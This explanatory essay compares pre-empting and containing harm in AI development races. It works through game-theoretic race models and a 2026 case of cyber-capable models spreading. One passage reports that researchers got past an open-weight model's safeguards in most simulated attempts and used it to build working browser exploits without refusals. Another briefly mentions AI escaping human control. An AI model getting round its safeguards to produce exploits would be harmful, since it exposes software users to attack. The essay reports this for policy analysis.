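# Preempting versus containing harm in competitive AI development races

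## Two ways a developer can reduce harm in a race

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compete to build more capable systems. Some capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale, are dangerous because they could cause severe harm. A developer that expects a dangerous capability to arrive, from its own laboratory or someone else's, has two broad strategies. Pre-emption means investing early to reach the capability before rivals, so as to decide how people use it or to prepare defences against it. Containment means limiting harm once a product is in use, by detecting the harm, withdrawing or correcting the product, repairing the damage or making the developer pay.

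A developer can do some of both, but pre-emption requires moving fast, and rivals may respond by moving faster. Containment lets a developer wait, on the assumption that someone will notice the harm and be able to stop it before it grows too large. The spread between April and December 2026 of AI systems that can break into computers illustrates this choice.

### The timeline of one capability

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's own researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave access to selected defenders instead of putting the model on general sale. The defenders searched critical software for flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing.

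A rival developer, OpenAI, was close behind with GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had observed, both in April. Both were closed models, which outsiders can use only through an interface that the developer controls.

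In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of such a model, so its developer cannot recall it. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because it thought the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. This finding comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so it needs outside support. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) offers some. It reports that researchers at Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on the Firefox browser and met no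 refusals.

Frontier capabilities kept advancing while others caught up. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two newer OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into a simulated network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview was first to defeat in April.

The extent of the harm done by the spread of the capability is still in dispute. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a claim made a few weeks earlier that an open-weight Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Lambert largely keeps to the claim, but became nervous about it after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October. The first weeks after GLM-5.3's release were calm, perhaps because the capability was less dangerous than many people feared, or perhaps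 because defenders had made good use of the months since April.

Pre-emption and containment act at different points on this timeline:

| Stage | What pre-emption can do | What containment can do |
|---|---|---|
| A first developer reaches the capability privately | Gives the developer a lead and a choice about how to use it | Little, because no product is in use |
| The developer restricts or releases the model | Restricted access lets defenders start before attackers | The developer can monitor use, ban abusers, and correct or withdraw the model |
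| Rivals match it | The lead over other companies ends; defences already in place remain | Each developer can correct or withdraw only its own model |
| An open-weight model matches it | The lead over the public ends | Nobody can withdraw the model; tracing attackers, repairing damage and claiming compensation remain |
| Harm occurs or defenders prevent it | Earlier defences reduce the damage | Victims and authorities find the harm, stop it and repair what they can |

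### What the two strategies include

A developer that pre-empts may have any of three aims, and they need different things to succeed.

One aim is to win so that a less careful rival does not. This works only if finishing first has a lasting effect. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) distinguishes races with a definite endpoint from perpetual races, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. A careful developer in a perpetual race has to win again and again, and the events of 2026 look much more like a perpetual race. The size of the lead also matters. A developer that is far ahead has less reason to give up safety for speed, as Askell and colleagues note from earlier economic work, whereas one that leads by a few weeks is under nearly the same pressure as everyone else.

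Another aim is to use the lead to build defences. The developer does not have to keep rivals out for good. It needs a lead long enough for the defences to reach the people who depend on them, and that can take longer than building them. In the Firefox tests GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is, so time spent finding flaws protects users only when the repaired software is on their machines. (Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed.)

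A developer may also want influence over common rules, expecting governments and other companies to listen to whoever builds the leading systems. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic appealed to broadly similar aims. The evidence that leading developers gain this influence is thin. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write some risk management practices into law. This suggests that company practice and law can converge, but not that being first gave any company influence over the rules.

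A developer that pre-empts harm changes what it does with its own systems. Pre-emption in this sense does not include attacking a rival's project by sabotage, theft or force.

Restricted access, which limits who may use a finished model, is a form of pre-emption because it depends on a lead. A developer can ration a capability only while others lack it. Withdrawal, correction and liability do not require a lead. A carmaker, for example, can recall faulty brakes even if it was not first to market. Liability means that the law makes a company pay for harm it caused, but it is unclear whether existing law can do this for AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that model developers, application builders, deploying organisations and users share responsibility.

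### Races, externalities, hazard and lead time

A race is a competition in which developers gain by arriving before their rivals, so each developer's speed affects the others' choices. Suppose a hospital will sign a long contract with whichever of two companies delivers first. If one company skips a month of testing, the other may lose the contract by doing that testing. Askell and colleagues list the usual sources of this gain: patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They also concede that latecomers often do better, because they can build on the leader's research and know more about the market. When latecomers have the advantage, the pressure to cut corners is weaker.

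An externality is a harm that a developer's choice causes to others and that the developer does not bear. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. A buyer can pay more for safer brakes, but the fault also endangers pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. A company that answers only to its customers will therefore spend too little on pedestrians' safety.

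The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it is 1% a month, the chance of disaster over a dangerous period of twelve months is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If racing shortens that period to eight months but doubles the monthly hazard to 2%, the chance of disaster rises to 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. With these invented numbers, racing would lower the total risk only if it kept the monthly hazard below about 1.5%.

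Lead time is how long one developer has a capability before the next developer, or the public, has it. The lead over the next developer can be much shorter than the lead over the public. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their capability jumps in the same month, while the public waited from April until late August to download GLM-5.3.

AISI measured closed models' lead over open ones by giving both the same tests and counting the months between models with similar scores. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, its closest match was almost seven months older. AISI's range of four to seven months is down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks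 to test on.

Later measurements are similar. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has broadly held, since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Measured from August, GLM-5.3 would be level with the closed models of early 2026 and somewhat short of Mythos Preview. The length of a lead therefore depends on which test decides when a rival has caught up, and an uncertainty of a month or two is large when the whole lead is about half a year.

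### The Collingridge dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described the general form of this choice in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects, so pre-emption means acting with little knowledge. Containment comes after people have seen the effects, when so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

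Problems with AI can be hard to detect early and hard to correct late. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that had extra training to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem. Late correction is hard because a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and fixing a model in use disrupts whatever relies on it. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

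Competition worsens the dilemma because other developers keep building while one waits to learn more. Once any of them releases the weights of a comparable model, the technology can no longer be withdrawn, even at great expense. But a leading developer also eases the dilemma, because its closed model shows what the public will have some months later. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Investing early can therefore produce some of the missing foresight, as long as it does not also make the danger arrive sooner.

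### Five quantities that decide the comparison

Beating a rival reduces harm only to the extent that the winner is more careful than the rival would have been. Tests of how easily users get around a model's safeguards measure part of this difference, but they don't measure what a company does before release. Z.ai's two-week delay shows some care at that stage, though it carries little weight against a release that nobody can reverse.

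The acceleration effect is how much one developer's investment makes its rivals speed up or become less cautious. Suppose attackers would have had a capability in month 12, but a careful company enters the race, its rivals speed up, and attackers have it in month 8 instead. If the company reaches the capability in month 3, defenders get five months to work with it before attackers have it, but everyone loses four months of ordinary preparation. Preemption helps only if the five months of working with the capability are worth more than the four months of lost preparation.

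Lead time limits what defenders can do. Only the time left after defences reach users is useful, so a five-month lead does not help someone whose software is repaired in the sixth month.

Containment depends most on detection delay, the time between the start of a harm and its discovery by someone able to stop it. If a harm doubles every week, a delay of four weeks makes it sixteen times larger. A developer can watch for misuse of a closed model, but it can't see how copies of an open-weight model are used on private machines, so the victims have to discover the harm themselves.

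Whether the harm can be undone also matters. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of humanity or more but allow eventual recovery from those that permanently end or cripple civilisation. They argue that the permanent kind calls for prevention, since nobody can learn from the failure afterwards. The distinction also applies to smaller harms. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. A release of model weights, such as GLM-5.3's, can't be undone, but most of the harms it leads to may be reversible, and in that case containment keeps much of its value.

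Researchers can study these quantities in four ways. They can use formal models to work out which way total risk moves when one quantity changes and the others stay fixed, but they have to assume the values. Experiments are the cleanest test of the acceleration effect, because researchers can vary a rival's position and see whether players give up caution. However, the players are not companies and the stakes are small. Observing deployed systems provides real lead times and detection delays, but doesn't show what would have happened if the developer had held back. Case histories show what a project's founders believed about their rivals, whether they were right, and what they did when they found out, but they cover only a handful of projects, which were not chosen at random.

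## Models of a careful developer joining the race

A careful developer that joins a race may win in place of a less careful rival. Total risk falls only if this benefit outweighs the harm from speeding up the rival.

### The break-even point

Take an illustration with invented numbers. One company is building a dangerous system alone, with a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company enters. It would carry a 10% chance of disaster if it won, and it wins half the time. The first company speeds up in response, and its own risk rises to 30%. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the total risk is

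0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

Entry brings no benefit, even though the entrant is twice as careful as its rival was at the start. It would be worthwhile if the rival reacted less strongly and harmful if the rival reacted more strongly. Competition may also lower the entrant's own standards, so the entrant's risk rises to 15% in the last column of the table.

| Rival's risk after entry | Total risk if the entrant's risk is 10% | Total risk if the entrant's risk is 15% |
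|---|---|---|
| 20% (no reaction) | 15% | 17.5% |
| 25% | 17.5% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% | 22.5% |
| 35% | 22.5% | 25% |

Let r be the rival's risk when alone, r′ its risk after entry, a the entrant's risk and p the entrant's chance of winning. Entry lowers total risk when r′ is below (r − pa)/(1 − p). An entrant that is unlikely to win can therefore raise the rival's risk only slightly before its entry increases total risk. If r is 20% and a is 10%, an entrant with a 25% chance of winning increases total risk once the rival's risk passes about 23%. With an 80% chance of winning, that threshold is 60%.

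All of this assumes that only the winner is dangerous. If instead both companies finish and either can independently cause a disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% even if the rival does not react, so entry increases the risk. This version fits a capability that several developers hold at once, such as the hacking abilities of 2026. In such cases, a careful entrant reduces risk only if it makes its rivals safer or uses its own system to protect people from theirs.

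### Hostility, skill and close rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far teams would cut their precautions if each responded rationally to the others. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and it succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

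A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e measures hostility between teams, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by skimping on precautions. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

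In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If hostility e falls to 0.5, the risk disappears for two teams but is still 60% for five.

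If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to accept a safety level Δ lower than the leader's. The leader can keep its safety level as high as Δ/e, because at that level the second team gains nothing by undercutting it. A leader ahead by 0.2 in a fully hostile race (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two. With µ and e at 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. A careful entrant could therefore raise the risk without winning, by coming a close second.

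Extra teams can lower the risk of disaster in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. The weaker teams then take the risks. A larger field makes it more likely that a strong team wins, and strong teams have less need to take risks. This happens only when skill matters much more than risk-taking. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. At µ = 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

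These results leave out most of what a careful entrant hopes to contribute. All the teams have the same payoffs, and a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. The model therefore has no reckless incumbent for a careful company to displace. It measures the harm from entry, which is the pressure that one more competitor puts on the rest.

### When developers differ in how much they want to win

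In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analyses players who differ in how much risk they would accept to win. Each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. If the loosest choice passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance, disaster strikes everyone. Otherwise, a less restrained technology is more likely to win.

A player that is stricter than its rival can relax to the rival's level without adding any risk, because the rival's choice already determines the danger. Doing so also improves its chance of winning. In equilibrium every player therefore chooses the same level, and a careful entrant behaves exactly like the company it worried about. Only the preferences of the player that most wants to win determine how reckless that level is.

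The number of players still matters. In Polborn's numerical example, even the player keenest to win values victory at only a tenth of what it would lose in a disaster. When a stronger technology gives a moderate advantage, the formula for the safest equilibrium puts the chance of disaster at 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. When it gives a very large advantage, the figures are 42%, 39% and 32%. A lone developer would be safer than any of these groups, so two is the most dangerous number of players. As more players join, a small drop in any one player's caution is less likely to decide the contest, so each has less to gain from recklessness.

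In this model, a careful company does harm by joining a monopolist but helps slightly by joining two existing rivals. The help comes from adding a competitor, so a reckless newcomer would help too, as long as it wanted to win no more than the keenest existing player. The result also assumes that loosening restraint costs nothing. Polborn notes that if players had to pay for a more dangerous technology, those who cared much less about winning might settle on a safer level.

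### Speed, safety and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the entry of a careful developer, among other policies. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe ("doom") but delays AGI.

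When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its resources to speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the conditional risk (the chance of doom given that somebody reaches AGI) also rises. Polborn's earlier model gave the opposite result for the third firm onwards. The two papers share an author, so their disagreement probably comes from different assumptions. In the earlier model, firms don't have to divide a budget, and each has a product ready when the contest begins. A race to arrive first with scarce researchers and computing power looks more like the later model. A newcomer with its own money is a slightly different case, because it enlarges the pool as well as dividing it.

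In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm when the market is below a critical size. Above that size the expected payoff is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains, in a piece from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a firm that stays out will still suffer from a catastrophe someone else causes, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related result, in which players race however large the catastrophe is because winner and loser suffer it alike. This reasoning may explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it. It also means that a firm's decision to join is not evidence that its joining makes anyone safer.

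Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also lower conditional risk when the number of firms is below the critical market size, because developers can spend more on safety alongside capability, but it raises that risk when there are more firms. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Total risk over a given period depends on when AGI arrives as well as on the conditional risk. Suppose, for illustration, that extra funding lowers the conditional risk from 20% to 15% but raises the chance that AGI arrives within ten years from 40% to 60%. The chance of doom within ten years then rises from 8% to 9%. Someone who thinks ten more years of preparation would be valuable could reasonably reject this funding, even though it makes each project safer.

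### Cautious public entry

The closest formal test of pre-emption by a careful developer is Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of "cautious public entry", in which a government sponsors an AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project can improve outcomes by offering a safer route to the technology and by encouraging private competitors to be more cautious.

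The second effect reverses the reaction in the break-even example. Commitments play a similar role in the model. If one company can convincingly bind itself to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too. Suppose a public project with a 5% risk wins a quarter of the time, and its caution lowers the private rival's risk from 20% to 15%. Total risk falls to 12.5%. Even if the public project never won, total risk would be 15% rather than 20%, provided the rival stayed cautious. Unlike a developer that pre-empts, which has to arrive early to do any good, a cautious entrant can therefore reduce risk even if it loses.

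A private company would find this hard to copy. It has to attract investors and customers, who may leave if it falls behind, and it can rewrite its safety promises when a rival gains ground. Competitors know this, so they have less reason to slow down. A government can fund a project that never sells anything and can write the project's priorities into law. A private entrant could have a similar effect if it could bind itself, for example through a contract that outsiders could enforce. Otherwise, it counts as another firm in the model, where adding firms increases both speed and risk.

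Public ownership does not guarantee caution either. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a 2024 recommendation to the US Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a project would be publicly funded but would lack the restraint that makes public entry useful. Even a cautious project might alarm a foreign government that could not verify its caution.

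Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments. This result gives little support to a private company that tries to be both careful and first. Welfare here also includes the benefits of AGI as well as its dangers, so an improvement in welfare is not always a reduction in risk.

Rivals may also differ in how much attention they pay to an entrant. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers who either always or never follow safety precautions, with the more successful behaviour spreading through a network. If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast in a short race, and the probability of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off with safe development. This problem was much smaller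 when a few developers had many connections and most had few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could then shift the whole group by influencing a small minority. A careful entrant with many followers might do the same. But in their model a disaster harms only the developers who took the risk. If it also harms bystanders and careful rivals, recklessness is penalised less relative to caution, and good behaviour should spread less easily.

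### Strengthening a careful developer that is already racing

Governments, investors and chip suppliers more often face a different decision, which is whether to help a careful developer that is already competing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this as a subsidy for computing power, or "compute". Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

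- performance: p = B × (compute spent on performance)^β
- safety: s = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the spending is, while α and β measure how fast the results grow with more compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and its chance of avoiding disaster is s/(1 + s). The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, every developer loses d.

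When developers are identical, making compute cheaper for everyone improves safety if θ is less than α/β. A higher price improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β, which means that higher performance makes systems harder to secure at a faster rate than extra compute makes them safer.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can push the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The other developers become practically unable to compete, so the subsidised developer no longer needs to chase performance and can use its subsidised compute for safety. Smaller subsidies can instead raise the chance of disaster. Jensen and colleagues add that the result for large subsidies would not strictly hold if developers valued performance for its own sake, for example because they wanted advanced AI sooner even without a rival.

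Whether it is better to back the more careful developer depends on what "careful" means. In one version, the careful developer believes that safety is difficult and its competitor believes that it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two beliefs are far enough apart, subsidizing the careful developer does more good than subsidizing the competitor. When the beliefs are closer, subsidizing the competitor is often better. If either developer can cause a disaster regardless of who wins, even a very large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that backing the careful one is better.

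In another version, the careful developer simply considers a disaster worse than its competitor does. In Jensen and colleagues' example, it considers a disaster twice as bad, and the subsidy halves the price of compute. Subsidizing the less careful developer then produces more safety at every value of θ in the example. If safety research is instead ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, subsidizing the careful developer is the better choice at high values of θ.

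This is because the two developers respond differently to pressure. If the careful developer is subsidized, its competitor cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the loss. Subsidizing the less careful developer relieves the pressure on the one more likely to sacrifice safety. The careful developer is then at a disadvantage, but it gives up relatively little safety to catch up.

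Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they had a computer search for equilibria at many combinations of values. They accepted a claim if it held at every point they tested, so the claims are regularities in a simulation and lack general proofs. The model also does not allow developers to enter or leave the race. Even so, it gives reason for caution about backing one leading company because it seems somewhat more careful than another, since the benefit is least dependable when a modestly more careful developer has a modest advantage.

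### The argument against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing even for a country that expects to win. They define racing as a national AI policy whose main goal is to speed up the country's own development and reach AGI before others. A company that enters cautiously and accepts that it may lose is not racing in this sense, so their argument applies only to the part of pre-emption that depends on speed.

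They accept much of the case for racing, namely that AGI may be possible soon and that the first to control it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They argue that racing is still a bad bet because AGI carries several largely separate risks. AI might escape human control, people might misuse an obedient system, or a frightened rival might start a war to stop its opponent from getting AGI. AI that helped one side find the other's nuclear submarines could also weaken the threat of retaliation that now discourages a first strike. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions would deal with the risk of losing control but leave most of the others.

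Many of the remaining remedies are social. Passing laws and negotiating treaties take time, and faster AI research does little to speed up either. Racing also weakens technical safety work. A test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

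Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain as much as racers hope. Domination might require a very large lead, and rivals can shorten a lead by stealing a model or training their own systems on its outputs. They could also sabotage the leader's data centres. A burst of AI-driven progress might create a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems.

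They summarise the disagreement with two sets of payoffs. The numbers below are for one of two rivals, and only their order matters.

| Outcome | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 5 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0 |

The first set of payoffs creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. With the second set, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Much of the difference comes from assigning a value of 5 to mutual restraint, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify by the benefits of cooperation and, less confidently, of deterrence.

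The strongest reply is that a determined rival will race anyway. Even with the second set of payoffs, a side that is sure its opponent will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts supporters of racing often cite, calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", as quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay that disputes the case for racing. RAND, an American research organisation, suggests on the basis of a model that incentives will favour acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate. Fear of falling behind may also favour acceleration. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

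Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They consider that certainty unrealistic, because one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. In 2025 they saw little sign that the race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. They also point to actions other than racing that could change a rival's mind, including agreements with inspections and penalties.

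Treating their payoffs as real quantities, for illustration, can show how much a rival's responsiveness matters. Suppose the rival will race with probability q whatever this side does. Holding back is worth 5(1 − q) and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q, so holding back is better while q is below two-thirds. Now suppose racing would make the rival certain to race. Racing is then worth only 1, and holding back is better while q is below 80%. A government could therefore think its rival will probably race and still do better by waiting.

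A careful developer can know that a rival is determined to race without knowing how much the rival will react to its entry. In the break-even example, if the rival does not react at all, its risk stays at 20% and careful entry cuts the total risk to 15%. But a rival that is determined to build AGI may still have safety tests that it would drop if a competitor came close. Entry is therefore justified only if the rival will continue anyway and has few precautions left to give up.

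## Models of a leading developer deciding whether to slow down

A developer that is ahead can use the time to test its systems and strengthen its safeguards, or to get further ahead. Its lead reduces risk only in the first case. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more precautions the larger its lead, but each team makes a single choice and the race is then over. Researchers have used other models to study when a leader will slow down if its rivals can keep going, and whether a greater danger makes it more willing to do so. The results range from the leader never slowing down to the leader always slowing down once the danger is large enough.

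### When the danger drops out of the decision

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan describes two players who can each deploy AGI at any moment. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the player that deploys (the leader) gets a share 1 − S and the other (the follower) gets S. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster, which costs each player D. The longer the players do safety research before deployment, the higher π is. Their expected payoffs are:

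- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers leading to following when the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. The players therefore race to deploy once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of the disaster.

The leader's expected payoff from deploying is positive only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The players then race once AGI is worth 12.5. If each player would lose 100 in a disaster, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when AGI is worth more than 37.5. If each would lose 1,000, that threshold rises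 to 262.5, but the players still race at 12.5.

This result depends on what happens to a player that waits. In Tan's model, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system instead, so waiting gives up the prize without making disaster less likely. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds back can expect to survive. The harm from a disaster then counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The same would be true of AGI if a developer expected its own restraint to keep its rival from deploying. Tan rules this out, arguing that the race has already begun and a player should therefore take its rival's acceleration as given.

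The model also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a winner could completely dominate its rivals. If the follower kept a quarter of AGI's value in the example above, the racing threshold would double to 25. If it kept half, neither player would have any reason to go first.

Tan suggests creating such a share by treaty. If a disaster costs 100, the players' combined expected payoff becomes positive only once AGI is worth 62.5, and guaranteeing the follower 40% of the value would delay deployment until then. Requiring a developer to post collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, could have the same effect, but the collateral would have to equal twice the cost of the disaster to one player. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, though a smaller sum would still raise the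 AGI value at which a developer would deploy.

A long lead can also let the leader slow down. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival cannot deploy for a long time, the leader loses nothing by waiting and can weigh the danger as a monopolist would. This protection disappears as the gap closes. A laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may even rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Racing because the rival seems less safe

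Tan uses the term "benevolent preemption" for racing to stop a less careful rival from deploying first. The disaster terms no longer cancel, because the player thinks the chance of disaster depends on who deploys. Leading then has an extra benefit of D × (π_self − π_rival), where π_self and π_rival are the player's estimates of the probability that it and its rival, respectively, would deploy safely.

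A worse potential disaster can speed up the race. Suppose a player in the earlier example believes that its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 75%. If a disaster would cause a loss of 100, the player's racing threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the loss would be 200, the threshold falls to zero, and the player would deploy an AGI with no economic value to keep its rival from deploying.

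Both sides can reason this way, although at most one can be safer than the other. Tan finds versions of the argument in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If a developer is right that its rival is less safe, going first does reduce the risk compared with letting the rival deploy at the same moment. But this can change if rushing reduces its safety research. In the example, the player's advantage disappears once rushing lowers its own chance of being safe from 80% to 75%.

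### When mutual restraint is stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allow for a rival that might hold back. In their RAND model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still reaches AGI first with probability x, which is less than half.

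A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than the danger, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. This can happen even when the danger is smaller than the whole advantage of being first, because accelerating only improves a country's odds of winning that advantage.

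Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, so that accelerating alone gains 16, and suppose c is 25. This country's payoffs are then:

| This country's choice | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 60 | 19 |
| Accelerate | 51 | 35 |

A country does better by matching its rival's choice, so accelerating is still the better reply to acceleration. This holds however large c is, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs c whatever it does itself. Tan's cancellation therefore reappears in the right-hand column, where the rival's acceleration has already created the danger.

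As with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, the better choice depends on q, the probability that the rival accelerates. Holding back is better when (1 − q)c is greater than the gain from accelerating alone. With the numbers above, that means q must be below 36%, but if c were 100, q would only have to be below 84%. Greater danger therefore deters racing, but only to the extent that a country's own restraint would remove the danger. Tan in effect sets q to 100%, so holding back is never the better choice, however great the danger.

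Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with some income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries earn more by both holding back than by both accelerating, because a country that accelerates first gives up that extra income in later rounds. This deterrent is weaker when AGI is likely to arrive soon, since there are fewer rounds in which to lose income. It also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated. In both versions, the countries agree on how large the danger is, which real rivals may not.

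### Pacing along a rising safety threshold

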